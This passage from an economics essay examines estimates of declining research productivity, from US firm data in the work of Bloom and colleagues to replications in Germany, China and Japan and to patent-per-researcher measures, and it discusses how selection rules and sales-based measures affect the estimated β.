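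Another study by Lichtenberg, *How Many Life-Years Have New Drugs Saved?*, estimates the effect of new drugs on years of life lost before age 85, covering 66 diseases in 27 countries from 2000 to 2013. One additional drug for a disease reduced the years lost by 3.0 percent if the drug had been launched within the previous 11 years, and by 5.5 percent if it had been launched earlier.

If these percentages stay constant, each new drug must save fewer years of life than the last. If a population loses 1,000 years of life annually to a disease, the first drug would eventually save 55 of them. After ten drugs, the annual loss would be 568 years, and the eleventh drug would save 31. The years of life gained per researcher would then have fallen by more than 40 percent, even if companies developed drugs as efficiently as before and each drug reduced the remaining loss by the same percentage.

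## US firm-level estimates

Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation for individual American companies, using two samples, because chips, crops and medicine may not be typical of the rest of the economy. A version of the argument about product variety could also still apply to whole fields. Some growth models treat each firm as a separate product, so if the number of firms working on corn or chips rose as fast as total research, research per firm would not have increased. Firm-level data address this concern too. Other economists have since applied the method to firms in Germany, China and Japan.

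### Why sales can stand for ideas

The first sample comes from Compustat, a database of the accounts of companies listed on the stock market. Company accounts contain no direct measure of technology, so Bloom and his coauthors use growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker instead. (Patents are another option, with problems of their own.)

Models in which some firms are more productive than others support using sales and employment to measure research output. In these models, a firm that finds a cheaper way to make its product can undercut competitors, so it sells more and hires more people. Market value is also a plausible measure because a firm's share price tends to jump on news that it has won a patent.

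In the simplest of these models, sales per worker does not measure a firm's productivity, though it seems the most natural way to do so. Workers move between firms until wages are equal, and wages are proportional to sales per worker, so a more productive firm becomes larger without selling more per worker. Bloom and colleagues include the measure because it is related to productivity in models where firms need a fixed number of overhead staff, and because sales and employment can grow for reasons unrelated to ideas.

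A β based on sales is not directly comparable with one based on productivity. If a 1 percent rise in productivity lets a firm cut its price by 1 percent, and customers respond by buying 4 percent more, sales revenue rises by about 3 percent. Since sales then grow three times as fast as productivity, a β of 1.1 for sales corresponds to 3.3 for productivity, close to the estimate for the whole US economy. If customers bought only 3 percent more, the productivity β would be 2.2.

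### Listed companies since 1980

Compustat has 15,128 firms that reported research spending at some point since 1980. Bloom and his coauthors average each firm's yearly growth over four periods: the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000 to 2007, and 2010 to 2015. They omit 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. To enter the main sample, a firm needs at least three yearly growth figures in a decade, positive average growth in that decade, and data for at least two consecutive decades.

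These rules exclude most firms. When sales are the measure of output, 1,712 firms have data for two decades, 469 for three and 149 for all four. The table gives the yearly fall in research productivity, with more weight on firms that do more research.

| Measure of output | Two decades | Three decades | Four decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Market value | 12.2% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
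| Employment | 10.3% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Sales per worker | 7.9% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

Research effort per firm grew in every sample, by 2.4 to 8.8 percent a year. Among the 149 firms with sales data for all four decades, effort rose 13.7-fold and research productivity fell 40-fold, so sales growth fell to about a third of its initial rate.

The working paper gives β only for the three-decade samples. As with crops, one can use these values to calculate average rates of output growth, and then use those rates to calculate a β based on effort growth.

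| Measure of output | Effort growth | Output growth | β from research productivity | β from effort growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.7% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Market value | 5.6% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Employment | 6.9% | 8% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Sales per worker | 2.4% | 4% | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The first method gives values about 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as the second because output growth slowed. If firms' growth slowed because ideas became harder to find, the higher values are more accurate. But growth also tends to slow as companies age. A start-up can double its sales every year for a while, whereas a company that already supplies most of its market cannot, however good its researchers are. To the extent that aging explains the slowdown, the lower values are more accurate.

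Other choices change the estimates less. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead of the graduate wage lowers each published value by 0.1 or 0.2, according to the Bloom and colleagues appendix. Setting λ to 3/4 reduces the fall in research productivity for sales from 11.1 to 9.4 percent a year, which lowers β from 1.1 to about 0.9.

### Differences between firms

Trends in research productivity varied widely across firms. Productivity rose at 22 percent of firms in the two-decade sales sample, 12 percent of firms with three decades of data, and 15 percent of firms with four.

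Only 3 to 5 percent of firms in each of the three samples had roughly constant research productivity, which Bloom and his coauthors define as a change of less than 1 percent a year. They take this as evidence against models with constant research productivity. But sales growth is so erratic that few firms would meet this definition even if their underlying research productivity were constant. If a firm's research effort stayed the same while its average sales growth was 9 percent in one decade and 6 percent in the next, its measured research productivity would fall 4 percent a year. The imbalance between firms with rising and falling research productivity is better evidence, because random fluctuations alone should produce about as many increases as decreases.

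### Selection on growth and survival

The most questionable selection rule excludes firms with negative growth. Bloom and his coauthors argue that a fall in sales is clearly not the result of innovation, and that negative research productivity makes no sense in their framework. But a firm whose research fails may well shrink, and excluding it makes research look more successful than it was. The rule also raises average growth in the sample, which tends to make β too low.

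Keeping shrinking firms in the sample, with any growth rate below 1 percent replaced by 1 percent, tests the rule that excludes them. This change increased the three-decade sales sample from 469 to 986 firms, but the yearly fall in research productivity changed only from 11.1 to 10.3 percent. Growth in research effort dropped from 6.7 to 4.1 percent a year, so slower sales growth accounted for a larger part of the fall.

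The 1 percent floor is arbitrary, and the result depends on it. If a firm's growth falls from 10 percent to −2 percent, the floor turns this into a tenfold fall. A floor of 0.5 percent would make it a twentyfold fall.

| Version of the three-decade sales sample | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Main sample | 11.1% |
| Growth below 1% set to 1% | 10.3% |
| Same, with as many of the highest growth rates capped | 8.9% |
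| Only firms whose research increased | 12.3% |
| No firms that shrank in any decade | 14.4% |
| Median yearly growth instead of the mean | 9.2% |
| Equal weight for every firm | 11.1% |
| Bounded growth measure | 6.4% |

The bounded growth measure, which Bloom and colleagues report in the published article, makes the largest difference. It divides the change in sales by the average of the initial and final values, so growth can never exceed 200 percent. If sales rise from $1 million to $9 million, ordinary growth is 800 percent but bounded growth is 160 percent. The much smaller decline under this measure suggests that extreme growth rates, probably from firms that were still small, produced much of the original figure. If average growth stayed near 10 percent, a decline of 6.4 percent a year would put β at about 0.6, close to the estimate based on effort growth.

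The sample also includes only firms that did research in consecutive decades, so it omits those that failed after the first. Their research would probably have produced little in the second decade, so leaving them out makes the average decline look too small.

The method also misses new firms. If every firm began with a burst of good ideas and became less inventive as it aged, while each generation of firms was as inventive as the last, research productivity would fall within every surviving firm but stay constant for the economy as a whole. Bloom and his coauthors answer a parallel argument about new product lines by pointing out that research productivity also falls in the national figures, and that answer applies here too. But then the evidence for an economy-wide decline comes from the national figures, and the firm data add little to it.

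### Manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2012

The second sample, used in the published article, avoids some of the limits of company accounts. It uses confidential data from the US Census Bureau, which counts factory sales every five years and surveys research spending separately. According to the appendix by Bloom and colleagues, the sample covers about 1,300 firms and draws on the manufacturing censuses of 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012. Each firm had to report research spending in at least one year of each decade.

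The census covers private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign companies, which Compustat mostly leaves out. Companies must respond, and officials check large firms' figures against tax records. This reduces the risk that companies exaggerate their research to impress investors.

Between 1992 and 2012, research productivity in these firms fell 7.8 percent a year, but this supports the Compustat results less strongly than it appears to, because research effort grew only 1.6 percent a year. The other 6.2 percentage points came from slower sales growth. If the two growth rates being compared are ten years apart, sales growth fell by almost half.

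The timing of the censuses makes this slowdown hard to interpret. The period from 1992 to 2002 includes the boom of the 1990s, while 2002 to 2012 includes the worst recession since the 1930s. Bloom and his coauthors could omit 2008 and 2009 from the Compustat sample, but not from the census data, which have only one sales figure every ten years.

The census also excludes sales and research abroad. If a company kept its laboratories in the United States but moved production to another country, its research would appear to yield less even if the new products sold well. Compustat's worldwide accounts avoid this problem.

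The result is therefore of little use for estimating β. If we assume that sales grew 5 percent a year on average, the method based on research productivity gives a β of 1.6, while dividing effort growth by sales growth gives 0.3. The first estimate is almost five times the second whatever the true growth rate. Choosing between them requires knowing how much sales growth would have slowed if the difficulty of research had not changed.

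Bloom and his coauthors also found that research productivity fell when they measured effort by the number of scientists and engineers instead of spending, so the decline doesn't depend on the wage deflator. But growth in research effort accounts for only 1.6 percentage points of the original annual decline. Even if the number of scientists had stayed constant, the slowdown in sales would have made research productivity fall 6.2 percent a year. To keep productivity constant, firms would have had to cut their research staff almost in half within ten years.

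### Growth that has nothing to do with research

Sales can grow for reasons other than research, such as buying a competitor, advertising more or operating in an expanding market. Bloom and his coauthors acknowledge this and offer several partial remedies. Averaging over a decade smooths out temporary fluctuations. Using the median year reduces the effect of a single large merger, and it lowers the estimated fall in research productivity only from 11.1 to 9.2 percent a year. Measuring sales per worker also helps, since a merger usually adds workers along with sales.

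None of these remedies corrects for a lasting change in market conditions, which can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a firm's research effort stays constant while its sales growth falls from 12 percent a year in one decade to 6 percent in the next. Its measured research productivity halves. If a growing market contributed 3 percentage points in both decades, research contributed 9 points and then 3, so its true productivity fell by two-thirds. If the market contributed 6 points in the first decade and none in the second, research contributed 6 points in both, and its true productivity did not fall.

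### Sales won from rivals

Research can also raise a firm's sales by taking customers from other firms, which economists call business stealing. In the three-decade sample, sales grew about 10 percent a year after inflation, far faster than the US economy. Some of this growth came from new markets and sales abroad, but much of it must have been taken from competitors.

Suppose two firms share a market that grows 3 percent a year, and both double their research. Neither gains market share, so both still grow 3 percent, and measured research productivity halves. If only one had doubled its research, it might have grown much faster. Under this method, the effect of competition would appear as diminishing returns to ideas.

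Bloom and his coauthors argue that their case studies help guard against such problems. Transistor counts and crop yields cannot rise just because one firm took another's customers. But Bloom and his coauthors also suggest that firms may have shifted toward defensive research. If so, part of the measured β reflects competition instead of the difficulty of finding ideas.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, make this central to their case against the idea that research has become less productive. They use the same official surveys of research and manufacturing, but with over 670,000 yearly factory observations from 1976 to 2018. They estimate how a factory's TFP varies with its parent company's research spending in the previous year, comparing firms within the same narrow industry.

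Doubling research spending was associated with about 0.7 percent higher total factor productivity from 1977 to 1991, and about 1.3 percent higher from 2008 to 2018. The increase was much the same when estimated using only the part of research spending predicted by tax credits, which makes it less likely that the association arose simply because productive firms chose to do more research.

The estimated return on an extra dollar of research also rose, from 8.8 to 23.5 percent a year, assuming research loses 15 percent of its value annually. Firms should expand research until its return no longer exceeds its cost, so Ando and colleagues looked for a cost that had risen. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research had fallen, so they concluded by elimination that research now becomes obsolete faster, because rivals replace each other's products sooner.

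They also estimated this rate of obsolescence from how much firms reduce their own research when rivals spend more. The estimate rose from about 12 percent a year in the first period to 32 percent in the last. Both figures are imprecise, and the increase is only about twice its standard error.

Faster obsolescence would make the Bloom method misleading for firms. If research adds 20 percent to a company's sales each year while rivals' new products remove 10 percent, sales grow 10 percent. If the same amount of research later adds 25 percent but rivals' products remove 20 percent, sales grow only 5 percent. The method would then show output per unit of research falling by half, even though each unit added more to sales than before.

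Still, the rising effect on TFP is not an alternative estimate of β. In the stock model from agricultural economics, β is the inverse of the effect of research on productivity, so the latest figure of 0.019 would imply a β of more than 50. That is far too high, because the figure covers only a company's own research and leaves out progress that all firms in an industry share. The TFP measure also uses revenue, so it can rise when a firm gains the power to charge more. Ando and his coauthors accept that aggregate productivity has grown little despite the extra research, but they dispute the explanation. If they are right, a β calculated from individual firms' sales is too high.

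Klüppel and Knott (2023, *Are ideas being fished out?*) test the fishing-out explanation more directly by estimating how a US firm's production of new knowledge depends on the existing stock of knowledge. They find that production rises with the stock, and that the highest research productivity of any firm has increased over time. Research productivity still declines from year to year after they account for knowledge and research labor, so they look for other causes.

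Their result may be consistent with a positive β. If knowledge production means the absolute amount of new knowledge, it rises with the existing stock whenever β is below 1. The estimates of 0.5 to 0.9 from effort growth would then be consistent with the result, but the estimate of 1.8 for employment would not.

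## Replications in Germany, China and Japan

The falling research productivity of American firms could have causes specific to the United States. The country has led the world in technology since the Second World War and grew exceptionally fast in the postwar decades, so its growth may have returned to normal. To see whether other countries showed the same decline, Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the firm-level method of Bloom and colleagues to Germany and China.

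### German and Chinese firms

The German data come from the Community Innovation Survey, an official EU survey that Germany conducts every year. They cover 64,902 firms from 1992 to 2017, with a median of 31 employees. The Chinese data cover the 3,947 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2001 and 2019. These companies are much larger, with a median of 1,775 employees.

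Boeing and Hünermund measure output in Germany and China by sales, employment and sales per worker. They also use market value for China, and sales of new products and services for Germany, where most firms have no share price. They calculate research effort by dividing research spending by a wage for highly skilled employees in Germany and for science workers in China.

The selection rules follow those for the American study's two-decade samples and again exclude most firms, especially in Germany, where the survey is voluntary. The German sales sample has 1,121 firms, less than 2 percent of the original number, and the Chinese one has 516, or 13 percent.

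| Sample | Firms | Effort growth per year | Change in research productivity per year | Change in the output growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, sales | 1,121 | 3.8% | −7.8% | −4.0% |
| Germany, employment | 1,317 | 2.8% | −7.0% | −4.2% |
| Germany, sales per worker | 966 | 1.5% | −2.4% | −0.9% |
| Germany, sales of new products | 230 | 4.9% | −3.7% | +1.2% |
| China, sales | 516 | 21.4% | −27.3% | −5.9% |
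| China, employment | 332 | 24.0% | −15.4% | +8.6% |
| China, sales per worker | 480 | 21.0% | −23.1% | −2.1% |
| China, market value | 601 | 21.2% | −29.3% | −8.1% |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, and is only approximate for China because the rates are so large. A value of −4 percent means that sales growth of 6 percent a year would slow to about 4 percent within a decade.

Across the four German samples, research effort rose by an average of 3.3 percent a year and research productivity fell by 5.2 percent a year, halving about every 13 years. In the Chinese data, effort rose by an average of 21.9 percent a year and productivity fell by 23.8 percent a year, halving about every three years.

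In the German sales sample, slower sales growth accounts for slightly more than half of the fall in research productivity. Growth in sales of new products, the measure most closely tied to innovation, sped up slightly. Research productivity still fell by that measure because research effort grew faster, but the sample has only 230 firms.

Boeing and Hünermund compare German firms with the US economy as a whole when they describe the German decline as very close to the American one. The German decline is smaller than the two-decade decline among listed American firms on every measure the two studies share. For sales, it is 7.8 percent a year, compared with 13.6 percent for the American firms, though it matches the figure for American manufacturers in census data. The replication therefore supports the direction of the American result better than its size.

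Calculating β also requires average output growth, which the paper does not report. If the German firms' sales grew 5 percent a year, β is 1.6 based on research productivity and 0.8 based on effort growth. If the Chinese firms' sales grew 15 percent a year, the two values are 1.8 and 1.4. Doubling the assumed growth rate would halve each β. For comparison, the three-decade American sales sample gave 1.1 and 0.7.

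### The end of catch-up growth in China

A country behind the technological frontier can grow by adopting machines and methods invented elsewhere. As it catches up, this source of growth runs out, and measured research productivity can fall even if new ideas are not getting harder to find. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *More R&D, less growth?*, attribute the Chinese decline partly to diminishing returns to catching up.

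Foreign technology could account for part of the measured fall in research productivity. In an example with round numbers close to those for Chinese sales, research effort rises eightfold between two decades while sales growth falls from 12 to 6 percent a year, so measured research productivity falls 16-fold. If foreign technology contributed 8 percentage points of growth in the first decade and 2 in the second, domestic research contributed 4 points in both, and its true productivity fell eightfold. For productivity to have stayed constant, research's contribution would have needed to rise eightfold, from 0.75 points to the full 6. Foreign technology and other outside causes would then have supplied nearly all growth in the first decade and none in the second.

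That is an extreme assumption, but much of China's research in the 2000s probably aimed at imitation. Copying gets harder as a firm runs out of things to copy, so research aimed at catching up has diminishing returns. But these returns depend on the firm's distance from the frontier, so a β estimated from them would not apply to a firm already at the frontier.

The timing of the decline fits this explanation. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, Chinese research productivity fell only 7.3 percent a year, close to the German figure for sales. Boeing and Hünermund interpret this as a sign that China is converging on the frontier and warn against extrapolating the faster decline.

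Other figures fit less well. According to Boeing (2020), in *Innovative China*, China's productivity is only about a third of the American level. TFP growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the early 2000s to 0.7 percent between 2009 and 2018, which Boeing finds surprising in a country with so much room to catch up. China's net payments for foreign intellectual property did fall from 15.9 to 10.2 percent of research spending between the 2000s and the 2010s, but research spending grew so quickly that the ratio could have fallen even if China bought more foreign technology than before.

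Government policy is another possible cause. Boeing argues that China's mission-driven programs steer firms toward projects with low economic returns. He also cites evidence that firms diverted research subsidies to other uses, which halved the subsidies' effect on research spending. If firms reported the diverted money as research, the measured growth of research effort could be wrong too. Boeing acknowledges that the data cannot yet separate diminishing returns from badly chosen projects.

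The share of Chinese firms in the sample that did research rose from 40.3 percent in the first decade to 90.6 percent in the second. If firms already in the sample had just begun research in the 2000s, they started from a very low base, as Intel did in 1971. Their rapid growth in effort would then be a poor guide to how much research a mature firm needs.

### Japanese industries

*On the Decline of R&D Efficiency* (Miyagawa and Ishikawa, 2019) uses data on industries instead of firms. Industry totals include new, shrinking and failing firms, so they avoid the selection problems of the firm samples. The paper measures output as TFP growth and effort as research spending divided by average hourly pay. For Japan, it compares 1996–2005 with 2006–2015, using a database of 100 industries, 54 of them in manufacturing.

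The result for Japanese manufacturing depends on whether 2009, when the financial crisis caused a slump in TFP, is included. With 2009, research productivity in the second decade was 65 percent of its level in the first, a fall of 4.2 percent a year. Without 2009, it was 141 percent of the earlier level, a rise of 3.5 percent a year, though it nearly tripled in chemicals and fell by 39 percent in metals.

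Leaving out only 2009 probably makes the second decade look better than it was. Measured TFP falls when factories stand idle and recovers when they reopen, so excluding the fall but keeping the recovery counts part of the rebound as technical progress.

Miyagawa and Ishikawa also ran regressions of TFP growth on research effort across the 54 manufacturing industries. In the simplest version, a given amount of research had a 37 percent smaller effect after 2005. That would be a fall of about 4.5 percent a year, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The estimated drop was much smaller when they added investment in information technology to the regression. They conclude that there is no significant evidence that research productivity declined in manufacturing, but this does not show that it stayed constant.

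Later data make a decline more likely. In *Declining R&D efficiency*, Miyagawa reports that TFP in Japanese manufacturing grew by an average of 1.96 percent a year in 1995–2000, 1.80 percent in 2000–2010 and 0.85 percent in 2010–2018. The financial crisis fell in the middle period, so it cannot directly explain the low growth in the last one. Research effort rose only 15 percent between the first and last periods.

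These figures give two rough estimates of β for Japan. Between the midpoints of the first and last periods, research productivity fell 5.9 percent a year and effort grew 0.9 percent a year. TFP growth averaged 1.5 percent a year over the whole period. Dividing the rate of decline in research productivity by TFP growth gives a β of 3.9, while dividing effort growth by TFP growth gives 0.6. The estimates differ so much because nearly all of the decline in research productivity came from slower TFP growth. Miyagawa points out that TFP also depends on workers' skills and how companies are organized, so the higher estimate assumes that neither contributed to the slowdown.

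When Miyagawa and Ishikawa replaced TFP growth with the ratio of new patent applications to existing patents, research productivity in the second decade was 56 percent of its earlier level. In Japan's information services industry, TFP fell while research effort rose. The idea production function cannot describe this, because in it research never makes technology worse.

### Other countries

Miyagawa and Ishikawa applied the same calculation to manufacturing in four other countries, with 2009 included. Research productivity fell 6.7 percent a year in Germany, 7.8 percent in the United Kingdom, 13.7 percent in France and 25 percent in the United States. The German figure is close to the 7.8 percent decline calculated from firms' sales, though it comes from different data and a different measure of output.

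The American figure implies a 17-fold fall in research productivity in about a decade, which reflects the method more than any change in research itself. When TFP growth is close to zero, a small further drop can make estimated research productivity fall by a large factor. The estimates also change greatly if effort includes only research beyond what is needed to replace obsolete knowledge. On that basis, research productivity rose 23 percent in the United States and stayed constant in Japan. But this net measure of effort can also be close to zero, and for Japan's electrical equipment industry it implies a 315-fold increase in research productivity.

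For the United Kingdom, Frontier Economics' *The pace of business innovation in a world of change* measures effort as business investment in intangible assets divided by the earnings of a full-time worker at the 75th percentile. Effort and productivity both rose from 1997 to 2008. Since the early 2010s, effort has risen strongly again while productivity has stayed flat.

South Korea had a similar slowdown. A Bank of Korea study found that firms' productivity growth fell from 6.1 percent a year in 2001–2010 to 0.5 percent in 2011–2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Corporate Productivity Slowdown Due to Decline in Innovation Quality*. The slowdown was even greater among innovative firms. Inui and Kim (2025) examine a different explanation in *Does the Productivity J-curve Explain Korea's Economic Slowdown?* They find that Korean firms that invest in research and software also build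 up intangible assets that their accounts leave out. If these assets take years to raise output, current TFP understates what the research has achieved.

The broadest recent study, by Czarnitzki and Confraria (2025) in *R&D Productivity*, followed the world's 2,500 largest corporate research spenders from 2004 to 2022. It estimates elasticities, the percentage by which a firm's output rises when its research rises by 1 percent. Between 2004–2007 and 2016–2019, the elasticity for patents fell from 0.19 to 0.15 in the EU, from 0.25 to 0.18 in the United States and from 0.32 to 0.28 in Japan. In China it was 0.62 in 2008–2010 and 0.61 in 2016–2019, a statistically insignificant change.

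These elasticities are closer to λ than to β, because they describe the effect of more research at a given time. Czarnitzki and Confraria also estimate the effect of a firm's accumulated research on its sales per employee. This effect fell from 0.17 to 0.15 in the EU and from 0.22 to 0.20 in the United States. In the stock model from agricultural economics, the EU figures would mean that β rose from 5.9 to 6.7. Both values are probably too high, since the estimates leave out progress that all firms share. The American patent result conflicts with *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which finds a flat or rising elasticity over 45 years of data on US firms.

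An older study, *Swedish business research productivity* (Ejermo and Kander, 2007), found that patents per unit of research spending rose in Sweden between 1985 and 1998, even though spending was growing fast. After adjusting for patent quality, they put the increase at 60 percent, or 3.6 percent a year. Most of it came from pharmaceuticals and electronics, while research productivity fell in services.

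### What the replications have in common

| Study | Country and years | Unit | Output | Effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing and Hünermund | Germany, 1992–2017 | Surveyed firms | Sales, jobs, new products | Spending divided by skilled wage | Fell 5.2% a year |
| Boeing and Hünermund | China, 2001–2019 | Listed firms | Sales, jobs, market value | Spending divided by science wage | Fell 23.8% a year |
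| Miyagawa and Ishikawa | Japan, 1996–2015 | Industries | TFP | Spending divided by hourly pay | Fell 4.2% a year, or rose 3.5% without 2009 |
| Miyagawa | Japan, 1995–2018 | All manufacturing | TFP | Spending divided by hourly pay | Fell 5.9% a year |
| Frontier Economics | UK, 1997–2021 | National totals | Productivity | Intangible investment divided by a wage | Effort rose and productivity stayed flat after the early 2010s |
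| Czarnitzki and Confraria | World, 2004–2022 | Largest research spenders | Patents, sales per employee | Spending, adjusted for inflation | Elasticities fell, but not significantly in China |
| Ejermo and Kander | Sweden, 1985–1998 | Firms | Patents | Spending | Rose |

Repeating the method in new data makes it unlikely that the American decline resulted from US accounting rules or an unusually good postwar period, but it does not correct any bias in the method. Boeing and Hünermund follow surviving firms as they age and exclude decades in which they shrank, as Bloom and colleagues did. If sales growth slows with age in every country, the method will show falling research productivity in all of them.

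Other causes of growth can also distort the German and Chinese results. The OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, an essay on those results, acknowledges that sales won from rivals can do this. It adds that a slowdown in the spread of technology between firms would look like a fall in research productivity. Alston and Pardey's objection to comparing growth with research from the same period applies to these replications too.

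Agreement between different designs is better evidence than agreement between two firm samples. The best example is Germany, where research productivity fell at similar rates in firm data based on sales and in industry data based on TFP.

The national results are also less independent than they look. In the Chinese and Japanese studies, all or most of the later period comes after the 2008 financial crisis, and leaving out the worst years does not remove the slow recovery. Weak global demand could reduce sales and TFP growth in several countries at once, and the method would attribute this to research in each of them. The Swedish study ended ten years before the crisis, but it measures patents instead of economic growth, so its different result cannot show how much the crisis mattered.

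## Patents per researcher as a measure of output

Sales and TFP can grow faster or slower for many reasons besides research. Patents measure ideas more directly, because an inventor receives one only after an examiner has judged the invention new and potentially useful. With patent data, economists can ask separately whether research still produces as many ideas as before and whether those ideas still produce as much growth.

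### Fewer ideas, or fewer patents per idea

In the 1980s and 1990s, falling patent counts were a main reason to think research was getting harder. Robert Evenson reported in 1984 that patents per researcher had fallen in many countries. Kortum (1993) studied the American decline in *Equilibrium R&D and the patent-R&D ratio*, using data from 1957 to 1989.

Some of the apparent decline came from the patent office. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, Griliches (1990) called the fall in US patent grants through most of the 1970s a "bureaucratic mirage". Applications barely fell, but grants depended mostly on how many examiners the office employed, and in 1979 it ran out of money to print approved patents.

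Counting applications avoids this problem, but applications also did not keep up with research spending. Between 1953 and 1987, applications by US residents showed no clear trend, while companies' research spending grew about 5 percent a year after inflation.

Inventors may have had as many ideas as before but patented fewer of them. The economist Jacob Schmookler blamed courts that had become hostile to patents in the late 1930s, delays at the patent office, and the growth of industries that relied more on secrecy. But Griliches calculated that changes in the mix of industries lowered patents per research dollar by only about 3 percent between 1957 and 1976. He thought rising wages might also have reduced patenting, because they made applications more expensive and minor inventions less worth patenting.

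Patent renewals provide some evidence that the average patent became more valuable. European patent holders had to pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, so their renewal decisions indicate roughly what it was worth to them. Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes used these decisions to adjust patent counts for value. Patents per scientist fell sharply in France, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1965 and 1975, but the estimated value of patent rights per scientist was stable in Germany and the United Kingdom and fell only slightly in France.

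Schankerman and Pakes estimated that 5 to 10 percent of patents accounted for half of the total value of patents. Their method measures the value of legal protection, not how much an invention improves technology. Griliches suspected that the number of patents per invention had fallen, but considered the question of diminishing returns unresolved.

### The response to spending and the drift over time

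Patents per researcher can fall for two different reasons. Extra research may produce a less than proportional increase in patents, which bears on λ, or the same amount of research may produce fewer patents as technology advances, which bears on β. A version of the idea production function for a single firm separates the two:

patents per year = constant × research^η × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas available to all firms, measured by past patents. The exponent η, the patent elasticity, is the percentage by which a firm's patents rise when its own research rises by 1 percent. As in Jones's version for absolute gains, the exponent on A is 1 − β, because the left side is the number of new patents.

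If the patent elasticity is 0.5, λ for the whole economy could still be higher or lower. If diminishing returns came only from the size of each research program, ten separate firms could produce ten times as many patents as one. But if the ten firms raced toward the same inventions, λ could be lower than η.

β determines how patents drift over time while a firm's research stays constant. If the stock of ideas grows 2 percent a year, patents at constant research rise 2 percent a year when β is 0, stay flat when β is 1, and fall 2 percent a year when β is 2. A flat trend therefore still means that research produces a shrinking percentage increase in the stock.

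Griliches estimated that patent applications rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in company research spending. Spending growth of 5 percent a year should therefore have raised applications by 1 to 2 percent a year. Applications stayed flat, so at constant spending they would have fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year. If the stock of patents grew 2 percent a year, a decline of 1.5 percent a year implies a β of 1.75. Assuming instead that applications rise in proportion to spending (λ = 1) would imply a decline of 5 percent a year and a β of 3.5.

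Older estimates of the elasticity vary widely. The literature survey in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists 0.12 to 0.3 for Kortum, 0.16 to 0.34 for Hall and colleagues (1988), and 0.56 for Pakes and Griliches (1984). Comparing different firms in the same year gives higher values, close to 1 for large firms in 1976.

Measurement problems may partly explain the low estimates from changes within a firm. Most research spending goes to development, which often comes after the patent application. If a company spends more on developing an existing invention, its research spending rises but its patents may not. Griliches points out that this makes the estimated elasticity of patents with respect to research spending too low.

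Comparisons of countries give limited support for a lower β. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (Porter and Stern, 2000) finds that a country's patents per unit of research rise in proportion to its own stock of past ideas, which would make β zero. But patents per unit of research stay constant or fall as the worldwide stock grows, because discoveries abroad raise the standard for a new invention. The paper also finds only a small link between patents and overall productivity growth. A country's past patents may partly reflect its laws and habits, so the result for the national stock is weak evidence that ideas do not get harder to find.

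### American firms from 1977 to 2021

The most detailed recent study is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (May 2026), by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas. It matches patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private American employers outside agriculture. Earlier studies mostly used listed companies or manufacturers, whose share of patents has shrunk. Manufacturers received 78 percent of the matched patents in the 1970s but 30 percent in the 2010s.

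Fort and colleagues also adjust for quality in two ways. They count the citations a patent receives from other firms' patents within five years. They also count breakthroughs, which are the top 5 percent of patents by a measure of how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The data on patent grants cover applications through 2016, but the citation and breakthrough data end in 2011 because both require several years of later patents.

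Official research surveys miss many inventive firms. Firms that reported research spending accounted for 65 percent of patents in the 1970s and 59 percent in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues therefore use payroll as another measure of effort, in three versions:

- pay in research laboratories
- pay in establishments that provide management or professional, scientific and technical services
- the firm's total payroll

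Firms with the second kind of establishment hold about 77 percent of patents, but the staff at these establishments include lawyers, accountants and advertisers. Total payroll covers every patenting firm, but it measures a firm's size more than its research.

With these data, Fort and colleagues test four possible meanings of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find:

1. Firms obtain fewer patents per research dollar.
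2. Extra research spending produces a smaller percentage increase in patents.
3. Firms obtain fewer patents at a given level of research.
4. Growth in a firm's patents brings less growth in its productivity.

Patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level in the Census data but fell among listed companies, as in the older studies. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose in both groups. These figures adjust spending for consumer prices, and dividing spending by graduate wages instead would make the increase larger. If those wages rose 1 percent a year faster than prices, the 1.5-fold rise would become about 2.1-fold over 35 years.

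A change in the mix of firms may explain some of the rise. This ratio includes only firms in the research surveys, which concentrated on manufacturers until 1992 and then expanded to many other firms. Griliches found that small firms had more patents per reported research dollar, partly because they do much of their research informally. Adding small firms to the surveys could raise the average even if no firm became better at research.

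Fort and colleagues compare each firm with itself over time, using a stock of past research that loses 15 percent of its value a year. They report that the elasticity of patents to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The table uses slightly different figures from the appendix, and each entry compares 1977–1981 with the last available period.

| Measure of effort | Patents | Citations | Breakthroughs |
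|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.38 |
| Professional and management pay | 0.26 to 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| Research laboratory pay | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.10 |
| Total payroll | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Listed firms' research spending | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.40 | 0.38 to 0.55 |

Most of the elasticities rose, and the few declines are small and statistically insignificant. All the elasticities are still below 1, so doubling a firm's research less than doubles its patents. At an elasticity of 0.48, doubling research raises patents by 39 percent.

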